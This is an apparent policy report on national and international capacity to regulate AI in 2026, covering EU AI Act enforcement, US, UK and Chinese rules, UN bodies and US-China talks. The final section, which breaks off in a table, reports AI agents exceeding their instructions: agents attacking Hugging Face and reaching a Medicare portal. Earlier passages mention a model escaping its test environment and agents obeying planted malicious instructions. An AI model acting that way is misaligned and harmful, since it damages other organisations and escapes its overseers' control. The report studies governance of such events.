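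## How much capacity have states and the EU built?

On paper, the European Union has an authority that can stop a single dangerous system. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose AI models, order corrections, fine developers and, as a last step, take a model off the market. It gained these powers more than five years after it proposed the law, and a unit of only about 40 people examines the most advanced models. Britain has a well-staffed testing institute but no law that would let it stop a release. The United States has a federal testing centre and a few state laws. China writes rules in months but reveals little about how it enforces them.

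### Five years from proposal to powers

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Council and Parliament agreed on a text in December 2023, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules apply in stages, with bans on certain practices in force since February 2025 and duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission gained the power to investigate or fine anyone over those models only a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 may have few users left by the time they must comply, which is generally August 2027, according to the American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

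Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the EU took about 18 months to adopt its rules for general-purpose AI models, another 14 to apply the duties and 12 more to make them enforceable. More than half of those 44 months came after the law was adopted. The starting point is debatable, since general-purpose models existed before ChatGPT, but an earlier start would not shorten the 26 months after adoption.

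The Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council approved on 29 June 2026, further delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers. It moved the duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and moved those for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The duties for stand-alone systems will therefore start to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The Omnibus also gave national authorities until 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, and added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery.

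The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on frontier models, so developers of the most advanced ones must still address large-scale dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The postponement is good evidence that the EU is slow to protect job applicants and borrowers from faulty AI, but we can infer little from it about the EU's ability to deal with a frontier developer.

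Regulators can also use older laws to address some AI harms while they wait for newer laws to take effect. In January 2026 the Commission used the Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms, rather than the AI Act to open an investigation into X over sexually explicit images made with its Grok tool (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

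### Who does the work in Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but it also promotes AI, so its total staff overstates its capacity for enforcement. The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and "societal good". In June 2026 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

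The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people, about half the Office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units to become available during 2027, which would bring them to roughly 110. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report from the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

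Advertised posts can take a long time to fill. In September 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year (Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*), which would have brought the total to about 160. Nine months later, Virkkunen put it at only a little over 140. These totals are rounded, and some recruits may have replaced people who left. Even so, the Office seems to have grown by about an eighth while its work grew considerably. It gained enforcement powers, and the Omnibus confirmed its role in supervising both general-purpose models and the products their developers build on them.

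The Commission has some outside help, though this does not replace permanent staff who can follow a case for two years. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the Office's lead scientific adviser. The Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, members of the public and companies that build products on someone else's model (The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). Whistleblowers may be especially valuable because they can reveal problems that a developer left out of its documents.

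### Missing standards and missing authorities

Most companies with high-risk systems will rely on technical standards to show that they comply. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has accepted, authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. Without such a standard, the company has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" means.

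In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce AI standards by April 2025. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. In October 2025 the two bodies took an exceptional step to speed up the work. They can now publish a draft without the usual formal vote if it wins approval when national members and other interested parties comment on it, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. They deal with the comments in the next version, so companies may build their procedures around a standard with known faults.

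The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, more than three years after the original request (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). It describes how providers should run a quality management system. The Commission must still review each standard and list it in the EU's Official Journal before the presumption applies (European Commission's *General FAQ*). A standard on AI cybersecurity is planned for publication in January 2027 (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*). The Commission also missed its own deadline for guidance on high-risk systems (IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*).

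The member states have been slower still. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which polices AI products on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify them. A month after the deadline, seven states had appointed an AI regulator (ECO News' *Portugal is not alone*). In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries out of 27, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that follows the Act, counted nine states in June that had named both authorities. By November, 11 states had met the requirement and 16 had not. Of those 16, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had chosen no authority, and the other ten had made only provisional choices (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026)). These counts use different criteria,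 so they do not form an exact series, but each is below half of the 27 states.

Estonia's digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, attributed her country's delay partly to the EU's decision to amend the law in the meantime, and said she would prefer a single authority for the whole Union (ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*). In the Omnibus negotiations, Germany suggested a later deadline or a pause before legal action against late states, and Ireland asked other member states to consider the idea, according to comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, however, wants the Commission to start legal action against late states.

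Pakosta's idea has some merit. Without it, small states would compete for the same few specialists, and 27 authorities may interpret the same law differently. But a central body would need far more staff than the AI Office has, and it would be further from the hospitals and employers that use the systems.

Neither delay slows frontier regulation much. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, and their developers can follow a voluntary code of practice instead of waiting for standards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, but the law still binds both companies.

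### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Virkkunen later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to *KI-Angriffe*, an October news agency report.

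The documents' title, "Simple request for information", caused some confusion about whether companies had to answer. For certain AI *systems*, a company may ignore a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading reply. For general-purpose *models*, the developer must supply what the Commission asks for. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model.

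The power to examine models before release is less certain. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the training-compute threshold, which can happen before anybody outside the company uses the model. But some lawyers argue that the safety duties cover only models on the market. A Commission official said that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, the Commission could act against a developer after such an escape but might not be able to demand better isolation beforehand. A court may eventually have to decide whether the rules apply even after an escape.

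By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for further details and had announced no fine or corrective order. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure the rules are fully enforced, if necessary with fines and removal from the market. The letter also notes that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as compute and test results.

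After four months, it is too soon to call the absence of fines under the AI Act a failure. The Commission opened its investigations of Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, in March 2024 and announced a fine of €890 million in the summer of 2026. At that pace, the first fine under the AI Act would arrive around the end of 2028. Donald Trump responded to the Google decision by accusing the EU of robbing American companies and threatening that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission therefore needs a willingness to withstand political pressure as well as evidence, and staffing figures don't measure that willingness.

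### The United States: federal tests, state laws

In the United States, the federal government can test frontier models but has little power to compel their developers, while the few states that have such power do little testing. The main federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, a small sum even for a public testing body.

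CAISI depends on agreements with developers. Under the first agreements, signed in August 2024, it and its British counterpart tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. It can also test open-weight models without permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of these models were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Such findings help buyers and other agencies, but CAISI cannot order a developer to fix anything.

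An executive order can widen the government's access to new models, but a later president can revoke it, as Trump did with the 2023 reporting rule. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. After the summer's incidents, members of Congress proposed requiring a "kill switch", a means of suspending a model that poses a severe risk. The proposal would add capacity only if it became law and somebody could check that the switch works.

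California went further with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

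New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

California's penalties are much lower than the EU's. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A $1 million penalty in California would hardly trouble the same company, though a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might.

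State officials also have to judge what companies tell them. The Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it probably has few people who can tell whether an account of an AI incident is complete. Two other California proposals would bring in outside expertise. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors. However, auditors who depend on developers for their income have a reason to be lenient.

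The industry argues that separate rules in California, New York and perhaps Illinois, where SB 315 deals with the same subject, will become a costly patchwork. The federal government has tried to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. According to a commentary published by eTrade for all, European institutions failed to deliver on schedule, while the US federal government is actively removing state rules.

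Only an act of Congress or a court ruling can cancel state laws, so the commentary goes too far if it means that the order itself does so. But the threat may still make a state hesitate to hire staff for a law that might not survive. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Their win probably makes a ban on state laws without federal duties to replace them less likely. A compromise that replaced state duties with federal ones could add capacity or reduce it, depending on how strict the federal duties were and whether Congress paid for inspectors.

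### Britain: good tests, no law

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is more than double the number of people in the AI Office's safety unit, although the Office serves 27 countries. Transformer attributes part of the difference to the British institute's ability to pay more than normal civil service rates.

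By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, some of them before release. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute published a detailed assessment of its cyber abilities within six days. It found that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network on its own (The EU AI Act Newsletter). This was unusually fast for a public body describing the dangers of a new technology, and it is evidence against the idea that governments cannot keep up with what AI can do.

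The government then wrote to business leaders. It could do little else about the model itself, because the institute has no legal right to see a model and no power to delay its release. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to work on binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a frontier AI bill. Regulators can still apply existing laws to particular uses of AI, such as the Online Safety Act to illegal images.

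Under voluntary access, developers may show more to technical staff who want to help than to officials who might fine them, and the institute does not have to spend time on legal disputes. But it is unclear what would happen if a developer refused to cooperate on the model that most needed testing. A legal right of access would be valuable mainly in that case, even if the institute rarely had to use it.

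### China: months from draft to rule

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. The final Interim Measures took effect on 15 August that year, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after the release.

The CAC was quick partly because it and other agencies could issue the measures without the legislature passing a new law. It did revise the draft in response to comments. For example, the draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final text requires them to take effective steps to improve its quality. Companies and citizens had little chance to block the rules, and nobody can tell whether a longer debate would have improved them further.

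The CAC moved almost as quickly on services that imitate human personalities, such as AI companions. It published draft rules in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. The EU's chatbot labelling duty covers only the first of these requirements. It began to apply in August 2026, more than five years after the Commission proposed it.

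There is evidence that China applies its rules. Public AI services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register before they launch, and 302 generative AI services had registered by the end of 2024. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 pieces of content. These are the regulator's own figures, and outsiders cannot easily check which products broke which rule, how the CAC chose them or whether a company could appeal.

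The figures also mostly concern the content AI products produce. The 2023 measures require content to reflect "core socialist values", so an assessor may spend much of the review checking whether a chatbot answers political questions acceptably. A system that passes could still help someone attack a power grid. China has shown that a state can decide on and apply AI rules within months, but it has published much less evidence on whether its regulators can find dangerous abilities in a frontier model.

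### Where capacity is weakest

| | Notice | Decide | Apply | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | About 40 safety staff, 60 outside experts, notification and reporting duties | Three years from proposal to adoption | Frontier duties since 2025; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Full powers since August 2026; requests for information, but no fine by late November |
| United States | Tests under agreements with developers; incident reports to California | State laws; no general federal law on frontier AI | California since January 2026; New York from January 2027 | Modest state penalties |
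| Britain | Over 100 technical staff; published one major assessment in six days | No frontier AI bill | Existing laws on particular uses | No powers specific to frontier models |
| China | Assessment and registration before launch | Four to seven months from draft rules to their effect | Hundreds of registered services | Many removals reported, mostly without details that outsiders can check |

Capacity has grown most at the first stage. Britain, the United States and the EU each now have a specialist body for testing frontier models, which none of them had before 2023. Their experts can often determine within weeks what a new model can do, if the developer gives them access to it.

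Enforcement is the weakest stage. Only the EU combines large fines with a duty on frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks, and it has held those powers for only a few months. China's regulators take action often, but mainly over content and consumer protection. The other stages may also be inadequate, and their weaknesses can limit enforcement. The AI Office, for example, may fail to enforce a duty because it lacks the engineers to prove a breach, which is a weakness in noticing.

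The main constraint also differs by jurisdiction. A short law might greatly improve Britain's ability to stop a dangerous release, while another 100 testers would add little to it. The EU already has such a law and would gain far more from the testers.

### Why spending ratios mislead

Commentators often compare government budgets with company spending to show that governments are outmatched. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $600 billion or more in 2026, nearly 7,000 times the British institute's yearly budget of about $88 million. The ratio does show that public testers depend on developers, because a tester on such a budget cannot build its own frontier model and has to ask them for access.

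But the ratio does not measure capacity, because inspecting something usually takes far less money than making it. Most of the $600 billion pays for buildings, chips and other equipment that a tester does not need. If the four companies halved their investment next year, the ratio would look twice as good, even though the institute's staff, powers and access had not changed. Budgets also barely reflect legal powers. A rule that makes developers pay for independent tests, for example, could produce more evidence than a large increase in public spending.

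Comparing a unit's resources with its workload gives a more useful measure of capacity. Suppose that examining a new model properly takes ten people six weeks. A unit of 40 people could examine about 34 models a year, which might well cover every important frontier release. If each examination took 20 people four months, the same unit could manage only six a year and would have to choose which developers to trust. In either case, if a developer handed over a model a week after releasing it, the unit could not examine it before release, whatever its budget.

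## How much capacity exists at the global level?

No international body has the right to examine a frontier model, before or after its release. Several bodies collect evidence about AI, bring governments together or publish principles, and a Council of Europe treaty creates duties for states that ratify it. But none of them can inspect or fine a developer that refuses to cooperate. The International Atomic Energy Agency has some power to inspect and enforce in the nuclear field. Its inspectors measure nuclear material at the sites states declare, and its board can report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its commitments.

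### What the UN can do

World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly settled its terms in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The members serve as individuals, review existing research and write a yearly report that must inform policymakers without prescribing policy. They cannot demand documents from companies, and their mandate excludes military AI.

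The panel's preliminary report came out in July 2026, 22 months after leaders asked for the panel. Governments spent the first 17 months agreeing on terms and choosing members, and the scientists needed only the remaining five. Later reports should therefore come faster, but a yearly report still suits questions about employment better than questions about the newest models, which are soon overtaken.

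The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva the same month, and its next meeting is due in New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion, but the meeting does not adopt rules. The Security Council is the UN body that can bind all members, and the United States and China each have a veto there. UN enforcement against a frontier developer would therefore need the consent of both governments, whose companies lead the field.

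### Summits, institutes and a treaty

At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. The summit also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Nobody could enforce those promises, but California and the EU later required similar documents by law, and the Seoul summit probably made those laws easier to write. The summits have no permanent staff, and each host sets the agenda. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

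The network of national AI institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024, does more technical work. Its members run the same tests on the same model, often in different languages, and compare the results. This helps small institutes learn from large ones and shows when a result depends on how an institute ran the test. However, the network has no right of its own to access models, and China is not a member.

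The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty. States that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people can seek remedies. Each state can choose how to apply these duties to private companies, and national security is exempt. A conference of the parties reviews what states report, but it cannot fine them.

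The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted AI principles in 2019. The Group of Seven (G7) added a code of conduct for developers in 2023. Companies can now voluntarily report through the OECD on how they follow the code, but nobody audits their answers. The OECD also tracks AI incidents, mostly by collecting news stories, so it usually learns of an incident after the press has reported it.

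China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The proposal emphasised shared technology and help for developing countries. Such a body could give poorer states training and equipment they lack, but nothing in the proposal suggested that it would carry out inspections or impose penalties.

| Body or process | Gather facts | Set rules | Verify | Enforce |
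|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yes, from existing research | No | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | Through discussion | No | No | No |
| AI summits | Commissioned a scientific report | Voluntary pledges | No | No |
| Network of institutes | Yes, through joint tests | Shared test methods only | Only where a member has access | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Reports from states | Yes, for states that ratify | Review of those reports | Left to each state |
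| OECD and G7 | Company reports and press stories | Voluntary principles and code | No | No |
| China's proposed organisation | Possibly | Possibly | Not in the proposal | Not in the proposal |

### Interests, powers and knowledge

In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues explain why governments have not filled the two right-hand columns. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, so it gains little from one that constrains them. China will not accept inspections that let outsiders see a model's weights or how a company trained it. UN negotiations run on consensus, so the text tends towards what the least willing state will accept. Most regulators still depend on developers for information.

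Wilkinson and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they blame politics rather than a lack of foresight. They also write that the diplomats who would negotiate an agreement remain largely unaware of AI's implications, that the consequences of failure are poorly understood, and that allies and rivals disagree over basic facts. These are problems of knowledge, which a scientific panel might reduce. It would be safer to conclude that better foresight is not enough. The United States' vote against the panel supports this, since the panel can only collect and summarise evidence, although US officials objected to the UN's role rather than to the science.

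The barriers also reinforce each other. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the size of training runs, neither could be sure that the other was complying, and no international body has the staff to check. A reliable way to confirm the size of a run without revealing the weights would largely remove one of China's reasons for refusing inspections. Technical capacity can therefore change what a state is willing to sign, though it will not help much if the state simply wants to win.

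### A dialogue between the two rivals

Six months after Chatham House described the discussion of global AI governance as being at a standstill, the United States and China set up a forum. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials first discussed AI within their trade talks in September. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no second round followed.

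After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while Beijing said "in November 2026".

Whether it did depends on what counts as an exchange. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which would satisfy the American wording. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the formal dialogue would follow on 27 November, again under the trade talks. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026) still carried a note that the dialogue was scheduled for that month. As of 4 December, it was unclear whether the officials had met.

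US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for Washington, said the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and try to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri's column proposes that they also address what developers must do before they release a system. Comparing test methods could help both governments notice more. Agreeing on duties for developers would mean setting rules, and neither government has announced a decision to do that.

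The incident channel meets a real need. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents from one country getting into sensitive infrastructure in the other. It is unclear how either government would now convince its rival that this was not a deliberate attack. A quick call might prevent retaliation, but the recipient would have to decide whether to believe it, and the caller would first have to know what had happened. The channel's usefulness therefore depends on domestic incident reporting. If an American developer took a week to tell Washington, Washington could not explain the incident to Beijing during that week. The two governments had also not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer the call, which the investor Stephen Wu called the real questions.

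The Shenzhen meeting produced a larger promise with less detail. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him stating the rule in two ways. Under the first, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and under the second, no "major military operation" starts without a human. The second could allow a drone to select its own targets once an officer had approved the operation.

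The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there is no official wording to settle which version the presidents meant. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi's own words, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), were broader and called for the two countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

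Trump's position on common AI rules is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. In the same period he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. He may see no contradiction if he objects to global bodies but not to a deal between two leaders. In that case, the US-China dialogue could grow while the UN's role shrinks.

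These events count against the strongest form of the Chatham House diagnosis, in which rivalry stops such forums from appearing at all, but they fit a milder form well. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The meeting ended with a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither side accepted a limit on what its companies may build. Wilkinson and colleagues had also allowed for cooperation in narrow areas, and their recommendations included back-channels modelled on the Cold War hotlines.

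Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks gives it senior officials and a regular timetable, which the 2024 meeting lacked. But the trade truce between the two countries faces a deadline in January 2027, and if the truce broke down, the AI dialogue could easily stop too.

### What 1,041 documents show

Chatham House looks mainly at the two leading states and at enforcement. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, studies international bodies and is much more hopeful. He and his colleagues at Cambridge's Bennett School analysed 1,041 policy documents that such bodies had produced over a decade. He counts nine bodies but names eight: the UN, the OECD, the WTO, NATO, the African Union, the G20 and two regional groups, APEC in the Asia-Pacific and ASEAN in South-East Asia. The bodies disagreed on methods but shared many aims, including accountable algorithms, data protection, help for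 workers and cooperation on security, climate and health. The team had expected them to split along geopolitical lines.

Turbov's main example is transparency. APEC economies have officials approve an AI system's use in advance. ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local terms, while the G20 has common principles that members can apply differently. He calls these approaches functionally equivalent, because each lets people examine, contest and correct AI decisions. If he is right, governments can cooperate by recognising each other's protections, without first writing identical laws.

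He also thinks agreement of this kind lasts longer than a treaty. A negotiated deal can collapse when a government changes, but institutions facing the same problem will keep reaching similar answers. If rivalry blocks one forum, another can continue. ASEAN, for instance, works with Washington on technical standards, with Beijing on its global AI initiative and with Delhi on infrastructure and skills, without committing itself to any of them.

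The agreement may be less independent than Turbov suggests. The G20 took its 2019 AI principles from the OECD's. The United States also belongs to six of the eight bodies and Indonesia to five, so some of the similarity probably comes from officials reusing the same language from one meeting to the next. Turbov does not explain how the team coded the documents or how much overlap counts as convergence. Governments also agree more easily on general aims than on specific ones. Almost any government can support "data protection", for example, even if it disagrees with others about whether the police may read the data.

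His transparency example has a further weakness. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a woman a loan. If the law only requires the bank to tell her that it used AI, she may have nobody to appeal to. If an official approved the system in advance, she may never find out that AI was involved. She can get the decision corrected only if a rule gives her an explanation, an appeal and someone with the power to reverse it. The four approaches could be equivalent in practice, but an analyst would have to find out by following real complaints, which policy documents do not record.

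### When paper becomes capacity

Agreement on paper can add to governance capacity by making later decisions quicker. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both drew on the OECD's definition of an AI system, which left their drafters with less to argue about. Shared terms also make it easier for companies to comply with the laws of many countries. Critics can use the shared language to show where a government has failed to follow a principle it endorsed.

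Agreement does much less for the later stages, because a principle doesn't appoint an inspector or give a court jurisdiction. Governments can endorse principles because doing so commits them to nothing. A simple check is to ask what would happen if a signatory ignored the text. The Commission can fine an EU company that ignores the AI Act, whereas a company that ignores the G7's code might suffer some damage to its reputation.

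Turbov's point about blocked forums is also weaker here than it looks. Having several forums helps if one can do the job when another fails. Eight forums that can discuss an AI system but cannot stop it can replace one another only for discussion. The WTO is a partial exception because its members can bring legal disputes against each other, but these disputes concern trade, and its appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

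His case is strongest for problems that national authorities can handle with some help, such as algorithms in public services or farming tools that need local data. Countries can solve these separately and copy what works. Dangerous frontier models are different, because a country's careful rules do not protect it from a model that a company releases in another country.

### Rules for data and digital trade

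Global rules for the wider digital economy are older than those for AI but not much stronger. The non-binding Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, covers internet access, online safety, data and AI. It led to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue and set up a working group on data governance, so its main results so far are forums for discussion. Wilkinson and colleagues mention that critics accuse it of settling for the lowest common denominator.

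Binding rules on data come mostly from individual countries and regions. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate and requires extra safeguards for transfers elsewhere. China requires a security assessment before companies export certain kinds of data. Some trade agreements forbid governments from blocking data flows without a good reason. In July 2024 about 80 WTO members settled the text of an agreement on electronic commerce. It covers matters such as electronic signatures and spam but leaves out the free flow of data, on which the members could not agree. The United States did not endorse the text.

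On an OECD index, the world is 8.5 per cent of the way to full digital trade integration. The index resembles the one that Luo and Pourmalek helped to build, of distance from a functional global system, but it measures how easily digital trade can cross borders under common rules. It does not measure whether anyone enforces those rules, whether people's data are safe or whether a regulator can test an AI model, so the low score is not strong evidence of a governance gap. A score of 100 would not necessarily be desirable either, since a country may have good reasons to keep its health records within its borders.

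More integration can even reduce a country's capacity to govern AI, because trade agreements can limit its power to inspect software. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada stops governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling its software, though regulators may still ask for code in a specific investigation or inspection. An official could therefore probably demand code after an accident, but would have a weaker legal basis for demanding it from every developer before release.

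### Who is left out

In 2024 a UN advisory body compared seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. The panel and the Global Dialogue have weak powers, but the best argument for them is that most countries had no seat anywhere else.

Computing power is even more concentrated. In Epoch AI's data for March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of known AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for everyone else. The data covered perhaps a fifth of the world's total at most, so the exact shares are uncertain, but no plausible correction would make them even. Wilkinson and colleagues write that many poorer countries put access to this equipment ahead of regulation. A government that depends on an American or Chinese supplier may reasonably worry that strict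 rules would leave it without the technology.

A country can judge the AI systems it uses without owning a supercomputer. For example, a health ministry that wants to buy a diagnostic assistant built on a foreign model needs doctors who can write test cases in local languages, a few engineers to run them, and a contract that lets it refuse the product or see what the supplier changed in an update. Running those tests costs a tiny fraction of what it cost to train the model. But many ministries lack the engineers and the bargaining power to get such a contract. Without them, a ministry has to rely on tests that somebody else ran, probably in English and on different patients.

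In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. Divided equally among the 118 countries that the advisory body found were not part of any initiative, that would be about $25 million each, less than a third of what Britain's AI Security Institute spends in a year. The money would have to pay for skills, data and computing as well as oversight. Neighbouring countries might get more from it by sharing one testing centre. The network of AI institutes could train the centre's staff, though Kenya was the only African country among the network's founding members.

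## How quickly did authorities respond to the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions and reached other organisations' systems, which tested national authorities' capacity to respond. By early December, no authority was known to have fined a developer over these incidents or ordered one to change its practices. Investigations and voluntary promises came sooner, although officials learned of some incidents months after they happened. The year's clearest example of a new binding rule was a response to a different problem, sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X.

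| Event | First official knowledge | First official action | First binding consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | By 16 July, when Hugging Face made the attack public; OpenAI's role by 21 July | Investigation by California's attorney general after the attack; Senate inquiry by 11 September | US demand for documents, 14 October; no order or penalty known |
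| Access to an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | 10 September, 84 days later | A hearing in Australia | None known |
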